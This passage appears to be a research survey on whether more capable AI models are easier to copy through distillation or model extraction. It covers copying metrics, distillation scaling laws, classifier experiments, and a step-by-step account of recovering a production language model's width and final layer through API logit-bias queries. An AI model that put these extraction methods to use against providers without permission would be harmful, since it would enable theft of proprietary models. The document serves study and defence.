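# How model capability affects vulnerability to distillation and extraction

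## What distillation and extraction are, and how copying is measured

In distillation, a developer puts many questions to a strong AI model, the teacher, and trains a second model, the student, to answer as the teacher did. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean named the technique in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). They wanted a cheaper alternative to averaging the predictions of many models, which gave better results than any one of them but cost too much to run for many users. A single student could do nearly as well. Developers now routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones.

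Distillation doesn't require the consent of the teacher's owner. Many developers sell access to their models through an API, which lets a customer's program send questions and receive the model's answers, and any customer can keep those answers and train on them. Model extraction means recovering a model's behaviour or parameters by querying it without the owner's permission. The research goes back to Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016). In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, they set up a digit classifier on Amazon's prediction service and needed only 650 queries to build a copy that agreed with it on every input they tested. Permission separates the respectable practice from the attack. A joint advisory by three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), warns of copying on a very large scale but describes distillation itself as legitimate and useful.

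### From prompts to a working copy

The copier starts by choosing prompts. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, compared six copying methods, four of which drew prompts from a pool of logged chats, maths problems and quiz questions. Another generated new prompts from templates and follow-up questions. The copier then sends each prompt xᵢ to the teacher T and stores it with the answer T(xᵢ). The query budget is the number of prompts the copier can send, which was 1,000 in most of these experiments. Before training, the copier can freely filter, clean or rewrite the answers, because this happens on the copier's own machines.

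Next comes training. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, write the goal as a search for the student S with the smallest total mismatch over the N stored pairs:

S = argmin Σᵢ L(S(xᵢ), T(xᵢ))

L is a penalty for each mismatch. For text, it is usually high when the student gives a low probability to the next token (a word or piece of a word) that the teacher wrote. Finally, the copier tests the student on questions that were not in the training set. The student usually has some relevant ability before training. Liu and colleagues used Llama-3.3-70B as a teacher and Llama-3.1-8B as a student, and the smaller model could already answer many of the test questions. A score after training therefore reflects both what the student could already do and what it learned from the teacher, which is why the student's score before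 training matters so much below.

In a variant called on-policy distillation, the student writes the answers and the teacher scores each token. Training raises the probability of tokens that the teacher rates as more likely than the student does, and lowers the probability of the others. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models II* (Fu, He and colleagues, 2026) lists several leading open-weight model families (models whose parameters anyone can download) whose developers use this method. It requires the teacher's token probabilities on text that the student wrote, which customers of a closed API can seldom get. On-policy experiments are therefore good evidence about how students learn, but weaker evidence about what an outsider could do with only API access.

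### What an interface reveals

How much a student model can learn from each query depends on how much detail the teacher returns. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) lists five levels of output for classifiers, in increasing detail: the top label alone, the label with a confidence score, the scores of the few most likely classes, the scores of all classes, and the raw numbers from which the model computes those scores. A label chosen from 1,000 classes carries at most log₂ 1,000 bits of information, or about ten. A full set of probabilities also shows how likely the teacher considered each wrong class. In Hinton and colleagues' example, an image of a BMW has a small chance of being mistaken for a garbage truck but a far smaller chance of being mistaken for a carrot, and a student can learn from that difference. When they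 trained a speech recogniser on 3% of the usual data, it classified 44.5% of test frames correctly if it learned from labels and 57.0% if it learned from the probabilities of a model trained on more data. Training on all the data gave 58.9%.

The simplest attack in Tramèr and colleagues' paper shows how confidence scores can expose a model's parameters. A logistic regression model with d input features computes a probability p = 1/(1 + e^−(w·x + β)), where the weights w and the constant β are secret. Rearranging gives log(p/(1 − p)) = w·x + β, which is linear in the d + 1 unknowns, so d + 1 random queries normally yield enough equations to solve for the whole model. A label shows only which side of the decision boundary an input falls on. For multiclass regression and neural networks, the label-only attacks needed up to 100 times as many queries as equation-solving.

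A language model's API returns at least the text, which shows the token the teacher picked at each position but not the probabilities of the alternatives. Some interfaces also return token probabilities, and some show the reasoning trace, the working that a model writes before its answer. The trace gives the student intermediate steps to imitate as well as the result. In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026), a student web-browsing agent completed 41.5% of tasks after training on the teacher's full traces and 33.6% without them.

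Providers have been closing some of these channels. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai et al., 2026) reports that many providers restricted access to token probabilities, which were once widely available, and that OpenAI and Anthropic began showing summaries instead of raw reasoning. Anthropic also removed prefill, which lets a user write the opening words of the model's response, starting with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Exposure is therefore largely a product decision, and it can decrease even as models become more capable.

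### Stealing weights and recovering training data

Someone who steals a model's weights takes the file that contains its parameters, usually by breaking into a computer or bribing an insider, and then has the model itself. Someone who copies the model only by querying it gets a different model that behaves somewhat like the original, and has to test how similar the two are.

Queries cannot determine the exact parameters of many networks, even in principle. Jagielski and colleagues point out that in a common type of network, multiplying a neuron's input weights by a positive number and dividing its output weights by the same number leaves every answer unchanged. Queries can at most produce a functionally equivalent model, which gives the same output on every possible input. Jagielski and colleagues achieved this for small two-layer networks, using outputs at very high numerical precision.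 Zhao and colleagues consider complete recovery impractical for models with billions of parameters. Partial recovery is possible, however, so the distinction between copying behaviour and taking weights is not sharp. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) cites work by Carlini and colleagues that recovered part of the weights of production language models through carefully designed queries.

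Recovering training data is a separate attack, in which the attacker tries to make a model repeat text it memorised, such as someone's email address. The people harmed may have no connection with the developer. *Securing AI Systems*, a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), lists this attack apart from model extraction. According to Zhao and colleagues' survey, larger models seem to leak more of their training text, but that finding concerns memorisation and is only weak evidence about whether a student can learn a larger model's skills.

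### Two questions, and three meanings of "easier to copy"

A more capable model may be more reliable on security-relevant tasks (finding or fixing software flaws, writing secure code, and resisting attempts to manipulate it), but it may also be easier to copy. If both are true, developers face a trade-off, because the models most worth deploying for defence are also the easiest to copy. If capability improves reliability without making copying easier, most of that trade-off disappears. Evidence for one effect does not establish the other, since a model could find every flaw in a program and still be very hard to imitate.

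"Easier to copy" can refer to how much a student learns per query, how much the finished copy is worth given what the copier could have had anyway, or how much the interface exposes. These can move in opposite directions. A small student may have difficulty learning from a very strong teacher's answers, and so gain less from each query, but still end up as a more valuable model because nothing comparable is free to download. Meanwhile, the provider may have hidden the strong model's reasoning traces and left those of its weaker model visible.

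Even "per query" is ambiguous. Libon and colleagues distinguish the query budget, the total number of calls to the teacher, from the data budget, the number of distinct prompts the copier has. The two can differ greatly. Fu and colleagues trained a student on a single maths problem and closed 69% of its gap with the teacher after 300 updates, but each update used 64 fresh answers from the student, so the teacher graded about 19,200 answers. A bigger query budget does not always help, either. One method that Liu and colleagues tested produced a markedly less capable student from 10,000 queries than from 1,000. Claims about learning per query are therefore hard to interpret without knowing the budget and the method.

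### Accuracy and fidelity

For a classifier, accuracy is the share of test inputs on which the student gives the correct answer. Fidelity is the share on which it gives the same answer as the teacher, right or wrong. With N test inputs xᵢ, correct answers yᵢ, and 1[…] equal to 1 when the statement inside holds and 0 otherwise, the formulas in Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025), in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, come to:

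Accuracy = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[S(xᵢ) = yᵢ]

Fidelity = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[S(xᵢ) = T(xᵢ)]

The distinction between accuracy and fidelity as goals for an attacker comes from Jagielski and colleagues. The goals conflict when the teacher makes mistakes, because a faithful copy should repeat them and an accurate one should correct them. Someone who wants a free substitute for a paid service cares about accuracy. Someone who wants to test attacks on a private copy before trying them on the real system needs fidelity, because the attacks have to work on the original too.

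A student with high fidelity to an accurate teacher must also be accurate. The two can only score differently on inputs where their answers differ, so their accuracies can be at most 1 − fidelity apart. Equal accuracy does not guarantee high fidelity, however. Two models that are each right on 90% of inputs agree on only 80% if they never fail on the same ones. Fidelity and accuracy conflict less as the teacher improves, since agreeing with a perfect teacher means being right. A student that closely imitates a weaker teacher also copies its errors. *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification* (2026) derives this for models with numerical outputs, where a student that imitates its teacher perfectly has exactly the teacher's error.

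Fidelity also depends on the inputs used to measure it. Jagielski and colleagues trained students on a small clothing-image task, using the teacher's own data and the same random seeds. The students' agreement with the teacher averaged 93.7% on ordinary test images and 65.7% on random noise. A copy can therefore match its target closely on a test set but behave very differently on other inputs. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) extends this concern to whether copies match their targets in fairness.

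The definition has to be looser for language models, because two good answers to an open question are almost never identical. Liu and colleagues instead scored how similar the texts were. Two of their student models had nearly the same average accuracy, 61.10% and 61.05%, but similarity scores of 0.337 and 0.073. The first had trained on the teacher's complete responses. The second had trained on answers taken from those responses, and seems to have learned how to solve the tasks without adopting the teacher's writing style. Measuring copying by similarity alone would have missed what the second model learned from the teacher.

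A student model can even perform worse as it comes to resemble its teacher more closely. In *Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training*, Acikgoz, Li and colleagues (2026) first used reinforcement learning to raise a student's score on maths and science tests to 38.5%, within 3.6 points of its teacher's. They then distilled the teacher into the student. The student's token probabilities moved closer to the teacher's, but its score dropped to 28.4%.

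### The share of the gap recovered

Raw scores are hard to compare across experiments, since students start at different levels and teachers lead them by different amounts. Fu and colleagues therefore divide the student's gain by the teacher's initial lead, and Acikgoz and colleagues use the same ratio under the name "distillation effectiveness":

Share of the gap recovered = (student after − student before) / (teacher − student before)

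A share of 0% means the student's score has not improved, 100% means it matches the teacher's, and anything above 100% means it exceeds the teacher's. The share is unreliable when the two start with similar scores. If the teacher starts 2 points ahead, an error of 1 point in the student's final score changes the share by 50 percentage points, but if the teacher starts 50 points ahead, the same error changes it by only 2. For this reason, *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026), a study of small models that summarise and classify text, reports the absolute gain next to every share. The share can also depend heavily on the test. In that study, the student recovered 92% of the gap on summary length but 12% on faithfulness to the source.

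An invented example shows why both numbers are necessary. Two copiers start with identical students that score 40 on a test. One trains its student on a teacher that scores 70, and the other uses a teacher that scores 90, with the same query budget.

| Teacher's score | Student before | Student after | Gain | Share of the gap recovered | Teacher's remaining lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 40 | 61 | 21 | 70% | 9 |
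| 90 | 40 | 65 | 25 | 50% | 25 |

Measured by gain, the stronger teacher is easier to copy, because the same number of queries raised the student's score by 25 points instead of 21. Measured by share, it is harder to copy, and its owner keeps a lead of 25 points over the copy, compared with 9 for the weaker model's owner. Both measures are valid. A copier who wants the best possible student will look at the final score and choose the stronger teacher. The stronger teacher's copy may also be more valuable than the difference in scores suggests. If a free open-weight model scores 60, the weaker teacher's copy improves on it by 1 point and the stronger teacher's copy by 5. A developer who worries about losing a competitive lead has more reason to look at the share and the remaining lead.

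A falling share therefore doesn't prove that a stronger teacher is a worse source. In the example, the student gains 21 points from the teacher at 70. The teacher at 90 starts with a lead of 50 points, so it would be the worse source only if the student recovered less than 42% of that lead. Researchers use the term "capacity gap" for cases where a stronger teacher leaves a student of fixed size worse off.

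## What theory and scaling laws predict about copying a stronger model

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts how good a model will be from quantities such as its size and the amount of training data. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) presents one for distillation, which predicts how much a student gains from a better teacher. Other theorists study whether queries can reveal a teacher's parameters, which depends more on the teacher's internal dimensions than on its skill.

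### The distillation scaling law

Busbridge and colleagues scored every model by its cross-entropy loss on ordinary web text. This is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token, so lower is better. A loss of 2.3 corresponds to a typical probability of about 10%. They measured the student's loss against the real text rather than the teacher's predictions, so it is closer to a measure of accuracy than of fidelity.

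Their law is:

L_S = L_T + (1/L_T^c₀) × (1 + (L_T/(d₁L̃_S))^(1/f₁))^(−c₁f₁) × (A/N_S^α + B/D_S^β)^γ

| Symbol | Meaning | Fitted value |
|---|---|---|
| L_S | Student's loss after distillation | predicted |
| L_T | Teacher's loss | measured |
| L̃_S | Loss the student would have reached by ordinary training on the same amount of real text | from a separate law |
| N_S | Student's parameters, leaving out those that encode the vocabulary | chosen |
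| D_S | Tokens used for distillation | chosen |
| A, α | How fast the mismatch shrinks as the student grows | 2,243 and 0.321 |
| B, β | How fast it shrinks with more distillation data | 24,181 and 0.637 |
| γ | Joint exponent on size and data | 0.764 |
| c₀ | How fast the mismatch grows as the teacher improves | 2.549 |
| d₁ | Ratio of L_T to L̃_S around which the student changes from the stronger learner to the weaker one | 1.315 |
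| c₁, f₁ | Steepness and smoothness of that change | 522.6 and 0.090 |

The student's loss is therefore the teacher's loss plus a mismatch term. Busbridge and colleagues trained models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters and fitted the law to 697 distillation runs, with errors of about 1% or less. The teacher's size and training data affected the student only through the teacher's loss, so a small teacher with long training and a large teacher with short training are interchangeable if their losses are equal.

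A better teacher lowers L_T but raises the mismatch term. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the teacher's loss falls from 2.4 to 2.3 while the mismatch rises from 0.15 to 0.20. The student's loss then falls from 2.55 to 2.50. If the teacher's loss falls further to 2.2 and the mismatch rises to 0.32, the student's loss rises to 2.52. The student's loss is lowest when a further small improvement in the teacher would raise the mismatch by as much as it lowers L_T. Beyond that point, better teachers produce worse students, which is called the capacity gap. In experiments by Busbridge and colleagues, better teachers at first helped students of a fixed size but eventually hurt them.

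### Why a better teacher can leave a small student worse off

Busbridge and colleagues also measured how far the student's predictions were from the teacher's, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(T‖S) = Σ T(a) log(T(a)/S(a))

The sum runs over every possible next token a, and T(a) and S(a) are the probabilities that the teacher and student give it. The divergence is zero when the two agree completely, and it rose with the teacher's capability in every case tested. By this measure, a stronger language model is harder to imitate, even over the range where it still produces a better student. (Stronger classifiers are arguably easier to imitate, because they make fewer errors and so have fewer peculiar mistakes to reproduce.) For students with 198 million parameters, the mismatch was concentrated where the teacher was most confident, plausibly because a strong teacher is often sure of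 the next token when it has picked up on a pattern that the student cannot represent.

That explains why the student stops improving, but not why it gets worse. Busbridge and colleagues prove that it can get worse in a simplified setting where each model is a weighted sum of fixed building blocks. The teacher can use more blocks than the student, and a cap limits the total size of each model's weights. For example, suppose the target gives a weight of 1 to each of four blocks, the student can use only the first two, and the cap limits the square root of the summed squared weights to √2. A teacher with two blocks learns the weights (1, 1), and the student copies them exactly. Both have an error of 1.41 because both miss the last two blocks. A teacher with all four blocks also gives weight to the two that the student cannot use, so it has to shrink every weight to 0.71 to stay under the cap.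 Its own error falls to 0.59, but the student copies only the first two weights of 0.71, and its error rises to 1.47.

The result depends on the cap, because without it the better teacher would keep its first two weights at 1 and the student would be no worse off. *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning* (2026) reaches a more modest conclusion in a model of classification: a low-capacity student learns only the part of the teacher's knowledge that it can represent. Theory therefore supports a ceiling on what a small student can learn more firmly than it supports a decline, for which the evidence is mainly experimental. Busbridge and colleagues found a decline in small networks trained on a synthetic puzzle as well as in language models. One student improved and then got worse as they widened the teacher. They saw a similar effect when they gave a teacher of fixed width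 more training data, so the teacher's size alone is not the cause.

### Students as large as the teacher, or larger

As the student's size and distillation data grow, the mismatch term shrinks towards zero and the student's loss approaches the teacher's. In Busbridge and colleagues' runs, some students larger than their teachers had lower losses than their teachers at moderate amounts of distillation data, but with more data, up to 512 billion tokens, their losses rose towards the teacher's.

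According to *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification*, a student's error on the real task depends partly on whether its differences from the teacher happen to offset the teacher's mistakes. A large student that has not finished imitating the teacher may differ from it in helpful ways, and perfect imitation removes those differences along with the harmful ones. A rival that wants to overtake the teacher therefore has to stop imitating early or add something else, such as real data.

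### Which copiers the gap holds back

The best teacher for a student gets stronger as the student grows. Busbridge and colleagues found that, with a fixed amount of distillation data, the teacher's ideal loss falls as a power of the student's size. More training also changes which teacher works best, which is why *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the capacity gap concerns learning resources as well as parameter counts. Someone distilling into a model that runs on a laptop may get little from the newest frontier model. The gap is much smaller for a rival laboratory that can afford a student of roughly the teacher's size and many more tokens, so it offers the least protection against the copiers who could do most to erode a developer's lead.

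It doesn't stop the small copier either, who can simply choose a weaker teacher. That might be an older model from the same developer.

A well-funded rival could also train a model the ordinary way. In Busbridge and colleagues' analysis, ordinary training matched or beat distillation when given enough data or computing power. Distillation was more efficient only below a budget that depends on the student's size, and only if the teacher already existed or had other uses. Training a teacher just to produce one good student was wasteful, but this objection doesn't apply to someone who copies a deployed model, because they don't pay to train the teacher.

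How much a copier gains over ordinary training also depends on the teacher's strength. All the distilled students with 198 million parameters reached a lower loss than they would have through ordinary training, but those with 1.82 billion did so only with teachers from the largest of four training budgets. A larger student gains little from a mediocre teacher, so greater capability can make a model more worth copying for a strong rival, even as the divergence between teacher and student grows.

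### How output scores reveal a model's width

Some attackers try to calculate a model's parameters instead of imitating its behaviour, as Tramèr and colleagues did with logistic regression. In a language model, the easiest place to start is the last layer. The model turns a prompt into a list of d numbers, called the hidden state h, and d is the model's width. The final layer is a table of weights W with one row for each of the v tokens in the vocabulary and one column for each hidden number. Multiplying them gives every token a score, or logit:

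ℓ = Wh = h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + … + h_d w_d

Here w₁ to w_d are the columns of W. The prompt changes the numbers h₁ to h_d but never the columns, so every possible list of scores is a combination of the same d columns. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) use this in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* to prove that the scores occupy a space of at most d dimensions, even though each list has v entries. The vocabulary is usually much larger than the width; for example, one version of the open-weight model LLaMA has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a width of 4,096.

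A toy model with a vocabulary of five words and a width of two illustrates this. The attacker can see the last three columns of the table but not the weights.

| Word | Secret weights | Scores, prompt A | Scores, prompt B | Scores, prompt C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| dog | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| fish | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| bird | (2, 1) | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| cow | (1, −1) | −1 | 2 | 3 |

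The hidden states were (1, 2), (3, 1) and (2, −1). In every row, the score for prompt C equals the score for B minus the score for A. Any other prompt's scores would also be some combination of the scores for A and B. Since only two of the columns are independent, the attacker concludes that the width is two. The attacker can also fill in missing scores. If a new prompt gives "cat" 4 and "dog" 3, the only combination that fits is A + B, so "fish" must score 7, "bird" 11 and "cow" 1.

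The attacker can also use the scores for A and B to recover the final layer, up to a transformation. These scores form the table WG, where G is the two-by-two table of hidden states for those prompts. The attacker cannot find G from the scores, because a model with final layer WG and hidden states G⁻¹h would give exactly the same outputs, since WGG⁻¹h = Wh. The attacker therefore learns the right space without learning which coordinate system the model uses inside it.

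Real interfaces add two complications. Log-probabilities differ from raw scores by a constant that changes with each prompt, which can add at most one dimension, as *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) explains. Rounding makes dependent columns look slightly independent. Attackers therefore calculate singular values, which measure how much the data vary in each independent direction, and look for a sudden drop. With Pythia-1.4B, an open-weight model of width 2,048, the number of substantial singular values stops growing after about 2,048 queries.

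### What Carlini and colleagues recovered

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) carried out this attack on five OpenAI models, with the company's permission. The API returned log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but its logit bias setting let customers add a number to any token's score. The researchers gave four tokens a large boost so that they appeared in the top five with a reference token. They then subtracted the boost and compared the results with the reference to get four scores per query, and repeated this until they had scores for enough of the vocabulary.

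| Model | Width | Cost to find width | Cost to recover final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct and asked Carlini and colleagues not to publish the last two. The researchers recovered the final layers of ada and babbage almost exactly, apart from the unknown transformation, and didn't attempt the other layers. Finlayson and colleagues, who independently found the same weakness, estimated the width of gpt-3.5-turbo at about 4,096.

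OpenAI then stopped logit bias from affecting the log-probabilities it returned, and Google also changed its API. These changes made the attack more expensive but didn't remove the underlying weakness. As long as customers can set a logit bias, an attacker can work out each token's score without seeing any probabilities, by finding how large a boost makes that token the model's first choice. Carlini and colleagues' most precise method of this kind needed 3.7 queries per score, compared with 0.25 for the original attack. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) reports that by late 2025 OpenAI was the only major commercial provider that still offered log-probabilities, and only for a handful of models, so the 2024 attack is largely unusable against the leading closed models.

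### How the cost grows with width

Finding the width d takes slightly more than d prompts, with slightly more than d scores from each, or about d² scores in total. Recovering the whole layer takes about d × v scores, where v is the vocabulary size. If the vocabulary stays fixed, doubling the width quadruples the number of scores needed to find the width and doubles the number needed to recover the layer. The price per query may also rise, as it did between babbage and gpt-3.5-turbo, but the attack remains feasible on large models despite these increases.

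Going further is much harder, especially for wide models. Most language models rescale the hidden state to a fixed length just before the final layer, so the hidden states lie on a sphere and the scores lie on an ellipsoid, or stretched sphere. Fitting that ellipsoid would narrow the unknown transformation G to a rotation or reflection. This takes about d²/2 complete outputs, or 8.4 million for a width of 4,096. When an API returns only a few probabilities at a time, the number of queries grows slightly faster than d³. The calculation takes time proportional to d⁶, so doubling the width multiplies the computing time by 64. In the 2025 paper, Finlayson and colleagues estimate that the queries would cost about $1,000 for babbage-002, over $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo and over $16 million for a 70-billion-parameter model at GPT-4 Turbo's prices. Extrapolating from small models, they estimate that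 the calculation for a model of that size would take thousands of years on the 64 processors they used.

These costs depend on width, which is only loosely related to capability. Wider models tend to have more parameters and be more capable, but a developer can also improve a model through better data or longer training. That would leave its width unchanged and make it no harder to attack in this way.

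### Why a final layer is far from a working copy

The final layer only converts a hidden state into scores. The earlier layers, which the attacker still doesn't have, compute that hidden state from the prompt. In the LLaMA models that Carlini and colleagues used for testing, the final layer holds about 131 million of the smaller model's 7 billion parameters (roughly 2%) and 262 million of the larger model's 65 billion (roughly 0.4%), so the stolen share shrinks as the model grows. They saw no obvious way to extend the attack past one layer, because the earlier layers are non-linear. They also saw no immediate practical consequence of losing the final layer.

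Theorists have since made progress on small parts of the rest. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) recovers the weights of attention, the component that lets a model combine information from different tokens, in a simplified setting, and states that the result has no immediate implications. *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* (2026) proves that queries are enough to build a functional equivalent of one kind of single-layer transformer, the architecture behind most language models. *Cryptanalytic Extraction on a Single Full Transformer Block with Arbitrary Precision* (2026) aims to recover the effective parameters of a complete block, but assumes that the attacker can see the block's output vector directly, whereas a deployed model stacks dozens of blocks and reveals only its final output.

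Another line of theory looks for a simpler model with the same behaviour, without trying to recover the original weights. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (2025) finds that a model's scores for whole sequences of tokens, not only for the next token, have low rank, meaning far fewer independent directions than they could have. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) builds on this. If the rank is at most d at every position, the model is equivalent to one that keeps d numbers in memory and updates them with a fixed linear rule for each token and position. *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2024) studies the related problem of learning a low-rank distribution by querying how it continues chosen openings. In these results, the difficulty of copying depends on rank, and there is no established conversion from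 rank to benchmark scores.

### Pretraining loss and useful skill

The distillation scaling law is more directly connected to capability, but only to the kind that loss on web text measures. Busbridge and colleagues found that scores on simple English-language tests of common sense and factual knowledge closely followed this loss. Most of their models scored close to chance on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and MMLU, a broad exam, so the experiments provide almost no evidence about how reasoning passes from teacher to student. The researchers also didn't test agentic skills, such as finding a flaw in a large program by running tools over many steps. Developers often build such skills through reinforcement learning after pretraining, and two models with similar losses on web text could have very different agentic skills.

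The students in these experiments also received far more information than an API customer does, because they were given the teacher's probabilities for the entire vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens at every token of text. Keeping only the top 128 probabilities raised the student's loss by 0.11, but also giving some weight to the real next token brought the loss back to within 0.01 of the original. A copier with plenty of real text can therefore make up for part of the information missing from an API's output. Busbridge and colleagues expected their broader findings to hold for students that train on generated text, but didn't test this. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) argues that results from full probabilities don't carry over directly to training on written reasoning, although tests of that kind of training have also found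 a capacity gap.

A newer law does cover reasoning. In *Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) fitted this law to the maths accuracy of Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The student's remaining error was almost proportional to the teacher's, and a teacher larger than the student brought little further benefit or did slight harm. However, on-policy distillation needs the teacher's token probabilities, so neither law covers someone copying a model from its finished answers alone.

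## Experiments on image classifiers of different accuracy

An image classifier answers every query with a label from a fixed list, so researchers can count how often a copy agrees with its teacher. They can also train or download many teachers of different accuracy for the same task. This makes classifiers the most direct test of whether a better model is easier to copy from its answers alone. The results conflict. In some experiments the most accurate teacher produced the most faithful copy, but in the largest comparison better teachers produced worse copies. Differences between the copiers seem to explain most of the conflict.

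### Three teachers for the same task

Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025), in *Attackers Can Do Better*, trained three teachers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs of animals and vehicles in ten classes. The first, a SimpleNet network with about 5 million parameters, classified 91.76% of the test images correctly. The other two were ResNet-34 networks with about 21 million parameters each. One started from random weights and reached 93.61%. The other started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, a much larger photo collection, and reached 97.14%.

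They then attacked each teacher in 180 ways, combining three student architectures, three sources of images, five query budgets from 1,000 to 45,000, and four methods of choosing queries. The teachers returned only their top label. When the student had the same architecture as the teacher and the copier sent 45,000 of the original training images, fidelity was 90.61% for the weakest teacher, 93.50% for the middle one and 96.84% for the best.

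That comparison changes the student along with the teacher, however. The SimpleNet student started from random weights and the ResNet students were pretrained. It is fairer to hold the student fixed:

| Student | Fidelity to teacher at 91.76% | Fidelity to teacher at 93.61% | Fidelity to teacher at 97.14% |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleNet, from random weights | 90.61% | 91.41% | 90.33% |
| ResNet-18, pretrained | 91.71% | 93.40% | 95.44% |
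| ResNet-34, pretrained | 91.95% | 93.50% | 96.84% |

Both pretrained students copied the better teachers more faithfully, but the SimpleNet student agreed with the best teacher slightly less often than with the weakest. The size of the effect also depends on the number of queries. For the ResNet-18 student, the best teacher's advantage over the weakest was 1.4 points after 1,000 queries and 3.7 points after 45,000.

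### Why fewer mistakes mean higher fidelity

Oliynyk and colleagues explain the pattern by splitting the test images into those the teacher gets right and those it gets wrong. Let a be the teacher's accuracy, p the share of its right answers that the student reproduces, and q the share of its wrong answers that the student reproduces. Then:

Fidelity = a·p + (1 − a)·q

A student usually reproduces right answers far more often than wrong ones. Any model that learns the task will arrive at the right answers, but a mistake often depends on accidents of one network's training. Suppose the student reproduces 95% of the teacher's right answers (p = 0.95) and 30% of its wrong ones (q = 0.30). A teacher with an accuracy of 0.90 then gives a fidelity of 0.855 + 0.030 = 0.885, and one with an accuracy of 0.98 gives 0.931 + 0.006 = 0.937. Each extra point of accuracy moves 1% of the images from 30%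 agreement to 95% agreement, which adds 0.65 points of fidelity.

In the experiments with matching architectures, p was 94.83%, 98.44% and 98.18%, and q was 43.57%, 21.13% and 51.40%, both in order of the teachers' accuracy. The mistakes were much harder to copy in every case.

For the pretrained ResNet-18 student, the same calculation from the published scores gives a p of 97.9% with the weakest teacher, 97.7% with the middle one and 97.0% with the best. The student became slightly worse at reproducing right answers as the teacher improved, but its fidelity still rose. If p and q had stayed at their values for the weakest teacher, the improvement in the teacher's accuracy alone would have raised fidelity to 95.8%, slightly above the 95.44% the student reached. The better teacher was easier to copy because it made fewer mistakes, and there is no sign that the student learned more from each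 answer.

The formula also shows when a better teacher becomes harder to copy. In the invented example, the gain disappears if p falls from 0.95 to about 0.90 while the teacher improves. Something close to this happened with the SimpleNet student, whose p fell from 94.8% with the weakest teacher to 91.7% with the best.

Oliynyk and colleagues describe the teacher's accuracy as a limit on fidelity. That is a good rule of thumb but not a mathematical bound, because a student can also reproduce some of the teacher's mistakes. Their ResNet-34 student agreed with the SimpleNet teacher on 91.95% of images, slightly more than the 91.76% that the teacher classified correctly.

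### A teacher that mostly supplies labels

The teacher's quality barely affected the student's accuracy in these experiments. ResNet-34 students trained on 45,000 original images reached 96.29% with labels from the weakest teacher, 96.67% with the middle one and 96.49% with the best. The weakest teacher's student beat that teacher by 4.5 points. The students had already learned a great deal about photographs in pretraining, and the copier had the original images. The copier therefore needed only labels, and the weakest teacher's labels were good enough.

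This makes it hard to say how much the copier took from the teacher. A fair estimate would require comparing the copy with a student trained on the same images but with labels from another source, such as paid workers or a free model. If that student did nearly as well, the teacher's owner would have lost little more than a labelling fee. Fidelity, the rate at which the copy agrees with the teacher, is not enough to measure the loss, because two good classifiers will agree on most images even if neither was trained on the other's outputs.

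Copies with high fidelity can also make different decisions about individual cases. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* tested this on census data by randomly switching off a small share of each copy's units to make thousands of variants. The task was to predict whether someone earns over $50,000, and at least one variant disagreed with the unmodified copy on 8% to 10% of people, even at settings where fidelity to the teacher stayed high. Someone who copied a lending model might therefore match its overall behaviour but refuse different applicants.

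### Hundreds of public models

Two years earlier, a much larger study had suggested the opposite. In *SECURITYNET*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) objected that security researchers usually attack models they have trained themselves, often without much care for accuracy. They collected 910 image classifiers published by others and ran most of their copying experiments on 389 whose makers had aimed for high accuracy on five standard datasets. The student was always a ResNet-18, trained for 30 passes over half of the teacher's training images with the teacher's full probabilities as labels.

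Zhang and colleagues found that more accurate teachers tended to produce less accurate students on the four datasets for which they give correlations. The correlation (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship) was −0.60 for SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, −0.69 for CIFAR-10, −0.84 for ImageNet and −0.87 for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. On ImageNet, the teachers' accuracy averaged 73.1% and the students' 36.3%. One of the largest teachers, a RegNetY-320 with about 145 million parameters, produced a student with 25.6% accuracy. According to Zhang and colleagues, Jagielski and colleagues had earlier found a negative correlation in a smaller experiment.

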